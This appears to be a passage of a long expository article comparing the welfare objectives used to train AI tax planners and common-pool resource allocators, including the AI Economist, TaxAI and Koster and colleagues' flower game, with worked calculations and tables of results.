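W(z) is the average importance the government gives to people earning more than z, scaled so that the population average is 1. α(z) compares the number of people earning about z with the number earning more. The elasticity e measures how strongly people's incomes respond to the share of each extra coin they keep. A higher rate at z collects money from everyone above z but discourages the people at z, so the best rate falls as α or e rises.

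Saez derived the formula for an economy in which everyone decides once how much to work and nobody's choice affects anyone else. In a simulation of that kind with 100 workers, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula. This is a useful check that the training works. In the building economy, the learned taxes did better than the formula:

| Gain over the Saez formula | Equality × productivity | Utility weighted by inverse income |
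|---|---|---|
| 2020, four workers | 16% | not a training objective |
| 2022, four workers, open map | 12% | 8% |
| 2022, ten workers, open map | 8.6% | 2% |

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also found that the learned taxes raised equality by 47% over the free market while reducing productivity by 11%. The product of equality and productivity was therefore about 31% higher.

One possible reason for the smaller gains in 2022 is a stronger opponent. In 2020 the researchers estimated the elasticity from observed incomes and tax rates. In 2022 this method gave about 0.87 for the four-worker economy, but when they tried a range of values, the Saez taxes did best at about 3. They used the best value for the comparison. (They changed other settings as well, so the two papers' margins are not strictly comparable.)

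The gap between 0.87 and 3 comes largely from trade between workers. Only the most skilled worker earns enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rises, this worker builds less and buys fewer materials. Prices fall, and the two least skilled workers lose income as a result, even though they never pay that rate. The Saez formula leaves out these indirect effects.

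The 8% gain comes from a fairer comparison than the 12% gain, because Saez designed his formula to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, not equality times productivity. Choosing the elasticity that gives the highest equality times productivity only partly makes up for this mismatch.

In the 2022 four-worker economy, the learned schedule taxes income between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and has low rates from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Zheng and colleagues write that they cannot explain the schedules intuitively, which would be a serious drawback for a finance minister who had to defend one. The schedules for the two objectives were similar with four workers and differed more clearly with ten.

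### The best ordinary tax depends on the objective

None of the three alternatives was trained on either objective, so comparing them shows how much the choice of objective matters. The Saez taxes beat the US federal schedule on weighted utility in every setting that Zheng and colleagues tried, but the US schedule often came out ahead on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The free market always had the highest productivity. Rawat likewise cautions that the ranking depends on the welfare function.

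The reversal may be partly due to how the two measures treat labour. Suppose a tax leads the poorer workers to collect more wood. Their extra coins raise the product even if the disutility of the work exceeds the utility of the coins. Weighted utility subtracts that disutility, so it may fall. The researchers did not test how much of the reversal this explains.

The choice of objective also mattered when people played the game. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them according to their results. The players could not trade, and the researchers cut the income brackets to a third of their size because people earned less than the trained agents. One learned tax schedule scored about as well as the Saez taxes on equality times productivity, and beat the free market by a statistically significant margin.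 On weighted utility, it significantly beat all three alternatives. The planner had trained on the product, yet its clear win over Saez came on the other objective. (The researchers took the two results from separate batches of 51 and 60 games.)

### How workers gamed the tax

Some workers learned to cut their tax bills by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. This works when the rates on high incomes are lower than those in the middle. A simplified schedule with the same general shape as the learned one would charge 10% on the first 40 coins, 60% on the next 120 and 10% on anything above that. Under this schedule, a worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 152 coins in total. A worker who earns 310 in one year and 10 in the other has the same total income but pays only 92.

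Under the US federal schedule, the same trick would increase the tax owed, because the rates rise with income. Over the two years, the tax would be about 65 coins on steady earnings and about 85 on uneven earnings. Zheng and colleagues saw no gaming under the US schedule. In 2020 they had seen it under both the Saez and the learned taxes.

This is legal tax planning, since the workers have no way to hide income. It lowers the planner's score only through the lost revenue, which the workers would otherwise have shared, because the score depends on the coins each worker has accumulated over the episode and not on how smooth yearly incomes are. The learned taxes lost more revenue as gaming increased, but they still raised the most revenue after those losses. The planner trained alongside these workers, so its reward already reflected the lost revenue.

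### What the product counts

Equality times productivity is close to an older measure of welfare, mean income × (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient. Economists associate this measure with Amartya Sen's *Real National Income* (1976). Stark (2025) cites Sen's article in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient into a Well-Behaved Social Welfare Function*, an attempt to build a welfare function from the Gini coefficient.

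The World Bank book *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* interprets Sen's measure as the average of the lower of two people's incomes, when the two are picked at random and the same person can be picked twice. This average, called the "Sen mean", equals mean income × (1 − G). For the four fishers, it is 25 × 0.75 = 18.75.

The AI Economist's version differs only in the stretched Gini coefficient, but this matters in a group of four. A short calculation shows that its product equals N times the average lower income over pairs of *different* people. The richest person never has the lower income in such a pair, so that person's coins do not count.

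The product is therefore a weighted sum of incomes, with weights that depend on each person's rank. For four workers, from poorest to richest, the weights are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0. With incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the weighted sum is again 66.7. If the richest worker's income rose from 40 to 400, total income would more than quadruple and equality would fall from 0.667 to 0.145, but the product would stay at 66.7.

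Letting the most skilled worker prosper can still raise the planner's reward, because that worker pays taxes and buys materials from the others. But the coins that the richest worker keeps add nothing to the reward. In Sen's version those coins have a small weight, because the four incomes, from poorest to richest, count in the proportions 7, 5, 3 and 1. The two versions are almost identical in a large population.

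### When a sum rejects a gain that harms nobody

Suppose two people each have an income of 1, and a new policy doubles the second person's income without changing the first's. The mean income rises from 1 to 1.5, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 1/6.

A designer who used a weighted sum might write the reward as mean income − w × G. It starts at 1 and ends at 1.5 − w/6, so it falls whenever w is greater than 3. A policymaker with such a weight would try to prevent the change, although nobody has lost any income. Smaller gains fail at lower weights. If the second person's income rose only to 1.1, a weight above 2.1 would be enough to reject the change. (The problem is not special to the Gini coefficient. With a positive weight on the Jain index, which falls from 1 to 0.9 when incomes go from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the threshold is 5.)

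| Objective | Incomes (1, 1) | Incomes (1, 2) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − 2 × G | 1 | 1.17 | Accepts |
| Mean − 4 × G | 1 | 0.83 | Rejects |
| Mean × (1 − G), Sen's measure | 1 | 1.25 | Accepts |
| Equality × productivity, the AI Economist | 2 | 2 | Indifferent |

The threshold also depends on the unit of money. If the same incomes are written as 100 and 200 cents, the mean rises by 50 and the change lowers the sum only when w exceeds 300. A fixed weight also has less effect on the score as an economy grows, because average income can rise without limit while the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1. Multiplication avoids both problems. Changing the currency multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so their ranking stays the same.

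Rejecting the change may sometimes be justified. Zheng and colleagues cite research that links large income gaps to lost opportunities and worse health, so the person whose income stays at 1 may suffer in ways that the income figures don't measure. A designer who believes this could estimate the harm and choose a high w to reflect it, but one who reached the same w by trial and error might never notice that the policymaker was blocking gains.

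The AI Economist's second objective can also fall when one worker gains and no one is harmed, because its weights change with income. Suppose a poorer worker has 10 coins and a richer one has 50. If η = 1 and labour is left out, utility is the logarithm of coins and the objective is about 2.57. If the richer worker's coins rise to 100, the objective falls to about 2.51. The extra coins reduce the richer worker's weight from 17% to 9%, which moves the average towards the poorer worker's lower utility, whereas with fixed weights the average would rise.

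### The exchange rate inside the product

Multiplying two goals does not avoid the question of how much each one matters. For small changes, a 1% rise in equality makes up for a 1% fall in productivity. This rate is built into the formula, and a designer can change it by adding an exponent:

social welfare = equality^a × productivity

The AI Economist uses a = 1. With a = 2, a 1% rise in equality would offset a fall of about 2% in productivity. The exponent acts as a weight on equality, since the logarithm of equality^a × productivity is a × log(equality) + log(productivity).

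In the 2020 results, equality rose by 47% and output fell by 11% compared with the free market. With a = 1, that gain in equality would justify losing up to 32% of output, so the actual loss is well within the limit. With a below about 0.3, the free market would be the better choice. Using the 31% rise in the product to judge the policy therefore means accepting the one-for-one rate between equality and productivity.

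A drawback of raising the exponent to favour equality is that, in the AI Economist's version, any value above 1 makes the planner reject extra coins for the richest worker. Those coins lower equality but leave the original product unchanged. With Sen's version, the planner still accepts the change from (1, 1) to (1, 2) for exponents up to about 2.2.

The one-for-one rate applies to percentage changes, not to points on the equality scale. An increase in equality from 0.2 to 0.3 is a gain of 50%, while an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 is only 12.5%. The planner will therefore give up much more output for the first than for the second. A designer may well want this preference, which a plain weighted sum of the two scores cannot produce.

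Researchers still use the product to compare methods. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained tax planners in the four-worker economy and reported equality, productivity and their product. Their planner infers hidden traits such as skill from the workers' behaviour. It matched the productivity of a standard planner and achieved much higher equality, so it would score higher at any positive exponent. A third planner increased equality but lost a lot of output, and had a lower product than Zhang and colleagues' planner. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) used equality times average wealth to judge taxes that a language model set in a different simulator.

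### No resource to run down

The AI Economist cannot show how a planner would treat a resource that people can destroy, because workers cannot permanently deplete its wood and stone. After a worker collects either material, the cell stays empty only until more appears there at random, and workers cannot build houses on these cells. Neither of the two objectives includes a term for resource stocks.

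Using the fishery's stock penalty as a third factor in the product would make the whole score 0 when the stock is full, because the penalty is then 0. A designer could instead multiply by the stock as a share of its reference level. That would introduce another one-for-one trade-off, in which a 1% fall in the stock would cancel out a 1% rise in income.

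## TaxAI and later tax simulators: growth, inequality and welfare as separate goals

The AI Economist multiplies equality by output, which fixes the trade-off between them before training starts. A designer can instead train a separate government for each goal and see how much the results differ. *TaxAI* (Mi, Xia and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator built for this, with up to 10,000 households. Its government can pursue economic growth, lower inequality, higher welfare or a weighted mix of the three.

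### Households, a government and real starting wealth

Each step in TaxAI is one year. A household decides how many hours to work and what share of its money to save. It earns wages and interest but cannot borrow. Its productivity drifts at random, and very rarely it becomes a "super-star" about 500 times as productive as average.

The government sets the level and slope of an income tax, the level and slope of a wealth tax, and the share of output it spends. It observes the wage and the averages for the richest 10% and the poorest 50% of households, but no individual accounts.

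*TaxAI* takes households' starting wealth from the US Survey of Consumer Finances. The first version used the 2013 survey, and the version presented at AAMAS 2024 used the 2022 survey. These data set the simulation's starting point but don't keep its later results realistic. Under some policies, output per head exceeds ten million. The paper gives no unit, but if the figure is in dollars, it is far higher than in any real economy. The results are therefore more useful for comparing goals than for forecasting.

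An episode lasts at most 300 years. It ends early if the Gini coefficient of income or wealth passes a threshold, if a household goes bankrupt, or if output cannot cover consumption and government spending.

### The four rewards

With the settings that Mi and colleagues use, the government's reward in year t is one of these:

growth = (Y_t − Y_{t−1}) / Y_{t−1}

inequality = −Gini(income) × Gini(wealth)

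welfare = sum over households of (ln c − h³/3)

mix = (Y_t − Y_{t−1}) / Y_t − ω₁ × Gini(income) × Gini(wealth) + ω₂ × welfare

Y is output, c is a household's consumption and h is its working time. Mi and colleagues describe ω₁ and ω₂ as the relative importance of equality and welfare, but they don't give a value for either, so a reader would have to look in the public code. The values matter a great deal because the welfare sum for 100 households can run into the thousands, while growth is usually a few hundredths.

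The growth reward and the growth term in the mix treat a slump followed by a recovery differently. Suppose output falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100. The growth reward divides each change by the previous year's output, giving −0.5 and then +1, a total of +0.5. The mix divides by the current year's output, giving −1 and then +0.5, a total of −0.5. The logarithm of Y_t / Y_{t−1} would give a total of 0.

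### What each goal produced

Mi and colleagues report numbers for the growth and welfare goals, but show the other two goals only as training curves. The table compares output per head, in millions, for 100 households. The methods are all forms of multi-agent reinforcement learning except the genetic algorithm, which evolves tax settings by selection and mutation.

| Training method | Growth goal | Welfare goal |
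|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 11 | 1.0 |
| BMFAC | 12 | 2.8 |
| IPPO | 16 | 8.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 15 | 12 |
| HATRPO | 17 | 17 |
| HAPPO | 16 | 16 |
| HAA2C | 14 | 14 |
| MAPPO | 7.3 | 7.3 |

With MADDPG, the growth goal led to eleven times as much output as the welfare goal. With the last four methods, output under the two goals is identical to every digit printed. Either the goal made almost no difference to these methods, or the paper's two tables use the same runs.

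The training method mattered at least as much as the goal. Under the welfare goal alone, output per head ranged from 1 million to 17 million across algorithms. BMFAC, which Mi and colleagues designed, reached the highest welfare score, 3,722. HATRPO produced six times as much output but scored about half as much on welfare. For the weighted mix, Mi and colleagues report that different algorithms favoured different objectives. A designer therefore cannot predict the outcome from the weights alone, because training may stop at quite different compromises depending on the algorithm.

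The free market, with no taxes, lasted one year and scored 2.9 on welfare, but its households chose their work and savings at random, whereas the households under the learned taxes had been trained. The welfare score also seems to build up over the years. *Think, Speak, Decide* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2025), which studies TaxAI households under a government that pursues only growth, defines social welfare as a sum over the whole episode. If the earlier figures are sums too, a market scoring 2.9 a year would have reached about 850 in the 293 years that BMFAC's economy lasted. That is still far below 3,722, but much of the original gap would then come from how long each economy lasted.

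### Multiplying two Gini coefficients

TaxAI's inequality term multiplies the Gini coefficient of income by that of wealth, so the penalty for severe wealth inequality is small when incomes are nearly equal and zero when the income Gini is 0. If both coefficients are 0.5, the penalty is 0.25. If the income Gini is 0.1 and the wealth Gini is 0.9, the penalty is only 0.09, although a few households own nearly everything.

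Because the penalty is the product of the income and wealth Ginis, the government has less incentive to reduce wealth inequality when income inequality is low. Lowering the wealth Gini by 0.1 cuts the penalty by 0.05 when the income Gini is 0.5, but by only 0.01 when it is 0.1. The government can also gain by trading one kind of inequality for the other. For example, moving from Ginis of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6 cuts the penalty from 0.25 to 0.24.

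The AI Economist also multiplies two scores, but both are things the planner wants more of, and a product of two goods is largest when neither is neglected. A product of two bads is smallest when one of them is close to zero, whatever happens to the other. A designer could repair the term by multiplying equality scores and rewarding the result:

(1 − Gini(income)) × (1 − Gini(wealth))

The two economies above then score 0.25 and 0.09 again, but now the higher number is better, so the verdict reverses.

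An example from Mi and colleagues shows how small the penalty can get. One household has 1,040 in wealth and an after-tax income of 72, and the other has 151 and 83. The Gini coefficients are 0.373 for wealth and 0.036 for income, so the penalty, which is their product, is 0.013, although one household is nearly seven times as rich as the other. Rescaling both coefficients to run from 0 to 1, as the AI Economist does, raises the penalty only to 0.05. Similarly, in the experiments, the free market had the most unequal wealth, with a Gini of 0.79, but its income Gini of 0.39 brings the product down to 0.31. MADDPG's taxes under the welfare goal gave Ginis of 0.61 for wealth and 0.58 for income, and their product is 0.35, which counts as worse than the free market.

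Neither coefficient measures consumption. When MADDPG pursued growth, the richest tenth of households earned just under 10% of all income and held 29% of the wealth, but accounted for 92% of consumption. These shares are calculated from the group averages that Mi and colleagues report. The same averages give Gini coefficients of 0.11 for income, 0.32 for wealth and 0.84 for consumption, though the true values are higher because the averages hide differences within each group. Households in the poorer half worked more than twice as much as those in the richest tenth but consumed about 0.5% as much. An inequality term based on income and wealth would mostly have missed that gap.

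### Rewards that depend on survival

Like the fishery's stock-only reward, TaxAI's inequality reward is never positive, so a planner maximising it would do best to end the run as early as possible by bankrupting a household. With TaxAI's discount factor of 0.975, a penalty of 0.25 a year adds up to about −10 over 300 years, whereas an economy with the free market's Gini coefficients that ended after one year would score −0.31.

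The stopping rules have the opposite effect on a government that pursues growth. In the MADDPG run, the government raised income and wealth taxes during the first 200,000 training steps, and both Gini coefficients fell. Mi and colleagues explain that the economy lasts only if it is fairly equal. Growth was the only term in the reward, but the threshold in the stopping rule gave the government a reason to redistribute. A designer who removed that threshold, perhaps to let episodes run longer, would also remove the system's only incentive for equality.

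### Governments that compete for capital

Households in TaxAI cannot move their money to avoid the wealth tax. Rawat cautions that rankings of learned taxes depend on the assumption that agents respond only through actions the model allows, and capital flight is an obvious response to leave out. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it. The simulation has several groups, each with its own government and, by default, 100 households. Capital flows from groups whose capital tax is above the average to those below it.

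Each government's yearly reward is

log(output) × (1 − Gini)

where a single Gini coefficient covers both income and assets. There are no weights, and Guo and colleagues say they take the logarithm to keep the numbers small and training stable. It also changes the trade-off. At an output of about 5 million, the logarithm is about 15.4, so 1% more output raises the reward by only 0.065%, while 1% more equality raises it by 1%. Equality therefore counts about fifteen times as much as in the AI Economist's plain product. If the same output were written in millions, the factor would be about 1.6. The plain product ranks policies the same way in any currency, and the logarithm gives up that advantage.

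Guo and colleagues compare their method, MGPPO, with standard ones trained on the same reward. They count how many years an economy lasts, up to a maximum of 300. Among other conditions, a run ends early if the economy runs out of capital, a household has negative assets, or, from year 21, the wealth Gini exceeds 0.85 or the income Gini exceeds 0.469. Because of these Gini limits, the survival score is partly a second measure of equality.

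| Groups and method | Years survived | Income Gini | Wealth Gini | Output (millions) | Consumption (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, IPPO | 300 | 0.277 | 0.224 | 5.16 | 26.0 |
| Two, MGPPO | 300 | 0.263 | 0.213 | 5.37 | 24.8 |
| Five, IPPO | 297 | 0.360 | 0.269 | 5.29 | 12.7 |
| Five, MAA2C | 276 | 0.367 | 0.278 | 5.64 | 10.3 |
| Five, MGPPO | 300 | 0.294 | 0.220 | 5.21 | 20.2 |

With two groups, MGPPO lowered both Gini coefficients by about 5% and raised output by 4% compared with IPPO, although only the drop in the income Gini is clearly larger than the margins of error. With five groups, it had the lowest inequality and the lowest output, about 8% below MAA2C's. A reward that puts so little value on extra output would favour that exchange. The survival gap is less certain than it looks, because the 95% interval around MAA2C's 276 years reaches 300.

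In every row, wealth is more evenly spread than income, the reverse of the pattern in surveys of real countries. These inequality results are therefore hard to apply to a real tax system.

### A language model that plans for one goal at a time

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, November 2026) uses a language model to plan policy instead of training a policy on a weighted reward. The model, a version of DeepSeek, proposes several tax or pension policies, runs each through a simulated US economy and picks one based on the results. It pursues one stated goal at a time.

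When its goal was to raise GDP, the planner generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.9% higher than when the same language model chose taxes without running simulations. When its goal was to raise social welfare, it chose higher and more progressive taxes, and welfare in the final year rose by 34.4%, while hours worked fell by 12.4% and GDP by 11.1%.

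These changes also appear to be measured against the language model deciding without simulations, so 11.1% is not the gap between a welfare policy and a GDP policy. That gap would probably be wider, since the planner moved taxes in opposite directions for the two goals. The 34.4% is also hard to interpret because utility has no natural zero, so a percentage change depends on where the scale starts.

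The fall in GDP depends on how much less people work when taxes rise, which is a weak part of the simulation. Its simulated households, trained on US survey data, predicted changes in each household's working hours with an error of 0.94, where guessing the average change for everyone would score 1. The model did much better on national totals, with one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital within 0.8% of the actual 2024 levels. But those forecasts don't test how well it predicts people's responses to a tax they have never faced.

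### The pension fund as a stock

Mi, Ming and colleagues also gave the planner the goal of building up the pension fund, which they use as a proxy for sustainability. This goal is the closest of any in these simulators to rewarding a stock directly. The fund's 2025 balance rose by 87.1%, while GDP fell by 2.5% and hours worked by 3.4%.

The planner raised the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5% of pay, an increase of 86%, which is almost the same as the increase in the fund. The balance also depends on investment returns and pensions paid out, but the match suggests that the fund grew mainly because workers paid more into it. The planner met its objective, but the simulated economy did not become noticeably better at supporting retired people.

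A pension fund is useful because it pays pensions. Once it can cover everything it has promised, another dollar in the fund is a dollar that a worker could have spent. A reward for the balance alone keeps rising past that point, until higher contributions discourage so much work that the fund stops growing. Cutting pensions or delaying retirement also raises the reward, and the retirement age is one of the planner's controls in this task.

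Fish stocks at least have a natural ceiling, the unfished level, which a policymaker can reach by banning fishing. A pension fund has none. The fishery's penalty can be adapted by choosing the promised pensions as the reference level:

fund penalty = min(fund − value of promised pensions, 0)

If the promises are worth 100 and the fund holds 80, the penalty is −20. Raising the fund to 100 removes the penalty, and raising it to 150 adds no further reward. A government can also remove the penalty by promising less. To prevent this, the designer would have to fix the promises in advance or count pensioners' income in the welfare term.

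## A shared pool managed for total gains alone

A reward for the size of a pension fund encourages a planner to build up money that nobody gets to spend. A designer can instead reward only what people take out of a shared resource, and rely on a long horizon to protect what stays in. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried this with real players in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. Their planner's reward is the players' total gains, with no stock penalty, fairness index or weights.

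### A field of flowers

Four players share a pool of 200 units, which the game presents as flowers in a field. In each round the planner divides some or all of the pool among them. Each player keeps part of the offer, called the surplus, and puts the rest back. Whatever they put back grows by 40%:

next pool = min(200, pool − offers + 1.4 × amount put back)

The pool holds at most 200 flowers and cannot recover from zero. If the planner hands out a full pool, the players have to put back about 143 flowers, or 71%, to refill it. They can then share the other 57 each round for as long as the game lasts.

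An earlier version of the paper, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues' *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), includes a sample screen that shows how quickly the pool can shrink. Four players receive 50 flowers each and put back 14, 0, 0 and 28. Those 42 flowers grow to 58.8, so the pool has lost 71% of its original 200 flowers in one round.

The researchers compared the planner with three fixed rules. Under equal allocation, each player gets a quarter of the pool. Each flower a player puts back becomes 1.4 flowers, but that player gets only 0.35 of a flower in the next round, so players are tempted to keep their flowers.

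Under proportional allocation, each player's share of the pool matches their share of what the group put back in the previous round. As long as the pool is below its limit, a player gets 1.4 flowers for every flower put back, much as if they tended a private plot. But a player who puts back nothing, even once, receives nothing for the rest of the game. The third rule is an even mix of the other two.

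### Practising on imitations of people

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can play. Koster and colleagues therefore recorded 537 games and trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each network predicts how much of an offer a person will put back, based on the current offers, the pool size and the history of the game. They then trained the planner on groups of four virtual players. Its objective was the total surplus over 40 rounds, with no discounting and no credit for flowers left at the end.

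In the first experiment, 640 new people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule and 40 under the planner. The researchers paid players for the rounds up to a randomly chosen one, to discourage them from taking as much as they could at the end.

| | Equal | Mixed | Proportional | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of surplus | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | just under 0.4 | just over 0.2 |
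| Pool survived to round 40 | 5% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| All four players still active at round 40 | 5% | 30% | 0% | about 36% |

The planner's groups earned about 150% more than groups under proportional allocation, the rule with the highest surplus of the three. The pool did not last significantly longer under the planner, so survival explains little of the gain.

Simulations in the 2024 supplement suggest another reason. Proportional allocation often leaves a single player in the game, and that player tends to put back too much. A player who receives all 200 flowers and puts back 180 keeps only 20. The 180 would grow to 252, but the pool stops at 200, so the player could have kept 37 more flowers and still refilled the pool. Koster and colleagues quote a maxim about such cases, "the monopolist is the conservationist's best friend". A stock penalty like the fishery's would not penalize this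 waste, because the pool is full at the start of every round.

### Low inequality after a collapse

Equal allocation had about half the planner's Gini coefficient, mostly because its games collapsed. When a pool runs out after a few rounds, no player has had time to accumulate much more than the others. On the sample screen, the four players have kept 36, 50, 50 and 22 flowers, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.16. This is lower than the planner's average, although the group has just used up most of its future income.

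A designer who rewarded equality alone would therefore prefer equal allocation to the learned planner. How much a combined reward is affected depends on its form. If proportional allocation's surplus counts as 1, the planner's is about 2.5 and equal allocation's is below 1. Multiplying surplus by 1 − Gini gives roughly 2.0 for the planner, 0.6 for proportional allocation and less than 0.9 for equal allocation, so the planner wins easily. With the weighted sum

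surplus + w × (1 − Gini)

equal allocation overtakes the planner once w passes some value between 15 and 25. Those weights look absurd on this scale, but the threshold falls if the designer measures surplus in a larger unit.

### The learned rule and a simple copy of it

The planner shared the pool fairly evenly when it was full, but when the pool was low, it favoured the players who put more back. To test whether the pool size caused this, Koster and colleagues gave the planner false readings of it in games with virtual players. When the reading was 90% too low, the planner's offers were about as unequal as those of proportional allocation. When the reading was too high, its offers became more equal.

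The planner also punished players briefly. A player who put back nothing typically received no offer for one to five rounds, then a generous one. This avoids the permanent exclusion that proportional allocation causes, but still penalizes players for taking everything.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. It splits one part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player put back, with

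part split equally = (pool / 200)^22

They chose the exponent by trying many values on the virtual players and taking the one with the highest surplus. Such a high exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

| Pool | Part split equally | Offer to a player who put back nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 flowers |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 170 | 2.8% | 1.2 |
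| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

Players can put back only whole flowers, so a player offered less than 1 cannot contribute. By this formula, a player who has dropped out can rejoin only once the pool reaches about 169. Koster and colleagues found this delay was important, because players who came back too early received too little to take a real part.

In a second experiment with people, the simple rule (a one-line formula) and the planner (a neural network) both produced higher total gains than proportional allocation, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two. The simple rule also had a lower Gini coefficient than either alternative, meaning that gains were shared more equally.

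### More surplus, less equality

The researchers next trained new virtual players on 990 games, including games under the first planner and the simple rule, and used these players to train a second planner. A third experiment compared the second planner with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. Groups under the second planner earned a higher surplus but had a higher Gini coefficient. The statistical evidence was much stronger for the loss of equality than for the gain in surplus.

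In a fourth experiment, groups got more practice by playing three games in a row, and this planner's lead over proportional allocation grew from game to game. The groups under proportional allocation did worse over time, even though they were told in the instructions that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer.

The 2024 supplement also tests the effect of adding a fairness term, a penalty on the Gini coefficient, to the second planner's objective. In games with virtual players, both inequality and surplus fell as the researchers gradually raised the penalty's weight.

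In the first experiment, the planner could beat proportional allocation on both surplus and equality because proportional allocation was far from the Pareto frontier. The second planner was probably much closer to the frontier, with less room to improve both. Leaving fairness out of the reward amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which selects the end of the frontier with the highest surplus. The researchers did not test the intermediate weights on people.

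The players preferred the simple rule to the second planner. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play with it again. This may be partly because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked, while players under the planner were told only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

The planner's behaviour may also have bothered people. According to the supplement, the learned planners sometimes excluded players who had just put back a sizeable amount, and the simple rule did this much less. A player who had cooperated and then received nothing could reasonably call that unfair, even if it had been explained well. Giving both groups equally detailed instructions would help separate the two effects.

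### Fifty players on a network

Qin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, used a larger test than a group of four with one pool. They trained a planner for networks of 50 simulated individuals, each with a pool shared with their neighbours. Individuals who cooperate contribute to their own pool and their neighbours' pools. The contributions grow by 50%, up to a limit, and the planner divides each pool among its members. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who earn more, and anyone whose resources fall too low can no longer contribute.

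The planner's reward is the population's average resources at the next step, with no term for cooperation or equality. It counts what individuals hold rather than what they consume, and their future contributions come from those holdings. The reward therefore works partly as a stock term, unlike the surplus in the flower game.

On networks where a few individuals have many neighbours, equal allocation led to almost no cooperation. Proportional allocation kept about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. Under the planner, nearly everyone cooperated by the end of 200 steps and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. That is close to the lowest value one could expect from equal sharing, because well-connected individuals belong to more pools. In simulations where everyone cooperated and every pool was split equally, the coefficient was still 0.28.

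These simulations also show that a Gini coefficient means little after a collapse. Under equal allocation, average resources fell to almost zero on all four types of network. The Gini coefficient approached 0 on three of them, because everyone was equally poor, and 1 on the fourth, because a very few individuals still had something. If nobody had anything, the formula would divide zero by zero. Qin and colleagues avoid this by adding a small number to the denominator, which gives a population with nothing a score of 0, or perfect equality.

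The planner learned from hand-written "teacher" rules as well as from the reward. In some training episodes, these rules made the allocations in place of the planner, and in some versions the planner also had to imitate them. One teacher was adapted from Koster and colleagues' simple rule. The researchers counted a run as successful if more than 90% of individuals cooperated.

| Teacher rules | Imitation | Successful runs | Average cooperation |
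|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 of 8 | 5% |
| Equal, proportional and simple rule | No | 0 of 8 | 24% |
| Equal and proportional | Yes | 0 of 8 | 61% |
| Equal, proportional and simple rule | Yes | 7 of 8 | 94% |

Every row used the same reward, and high cooperation would have scored well in all of them. But an untrained planner soon drives the population into poverty, which leaves the planner little to learn from. A designer who saw only the first row might think the reward was at fault and add a stock penalty, when the planner mainly needed a better starting point.

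The results are also weaker evidence that rewarding average resources leads to equality. The planner started from a rule that already shared fairly evenly when resources were plentiful, and it may have continued to do so even though the researchers phased out imitation during the first half of training. Qin and colleagues caution that their reward does not guarantee a low Gini coefficient, because average resources can be high even when inequality is great.

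The planner was less reliable outside its training conditions. On new networks and over 20,000 steps, its early gains faded on two of the four network types and inequality rose. The researchers derived a simpler rule from it, based on local resources and the number of neighbours, that kept cooperation high on all four types.

### When total gains protect a stock

Suppose one owner controls a resource and wants the largest discounted total harvest. Leaving one more unit in the stock reduces the current harvest by one unit. If that unit grows to 1.4 units by the next step, it is worth 1.4 × γ units of harvest today, where γ is the discount factor. The owner gains by leaving it whenever 1.4 × γ is greater than 1.

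Cattoni, South and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets*, give the general condition, which comes from earlier work by Reed:

f′(s) = 1/γ

Here s is the stock left after the harvest, f(s) is the stock at the next step, and f′(s) is how much one extra unit left behind adds to that next stock. In the flower game, each flower left behind adds 1.4 to the next stock, up to 143 flowers, and any beyond that add nothing. The owner should therefore leave 143 flowers if the discount factor is above 1/1.4, or about 0.71, and take them all if it is lower. The fishery's growth rule is smoother, and a nearly empty stock can multiply by 2.7 in one step, so the owner leaves some fish even at much lower discount factors.

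| Discount factor per step | Left in the flower pool (% of the maximum) | Left in the fishery (% of the unfished level) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 71% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 15% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 0% |

(These figures are calculations from the two growth rules, for an owner with no final step to plan for.)

Real stocks often grow more slowly. Cattoni and colleagues fitted a growth rule of the same form as the flower pool's to data from 284 fisheries. By their median estimate, a small stock multiplies by 1.27 a year, which puts the threshold at a yearly discount factor of about 0.79. Few governments discount the future that steeply, but a designer can do it by accident, because the discount factor in reinforcement learning applies to each step. For this typical stock, a factor of 0.99 stays above the threshold if a step is a month, since it compounds to 0.89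 a year. If a step is a week, it compounds to 0.59, and the best policy for total harvest is to catch the entire stock.

Even a fast-growing species can still be at risk if it needs a minimum population to survive. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that a sole owner may then do best by harvesting a small enough stock to extinction, whatever the discount rate. A welfare-only planner that takes over a badly depleted fishery could do the same.

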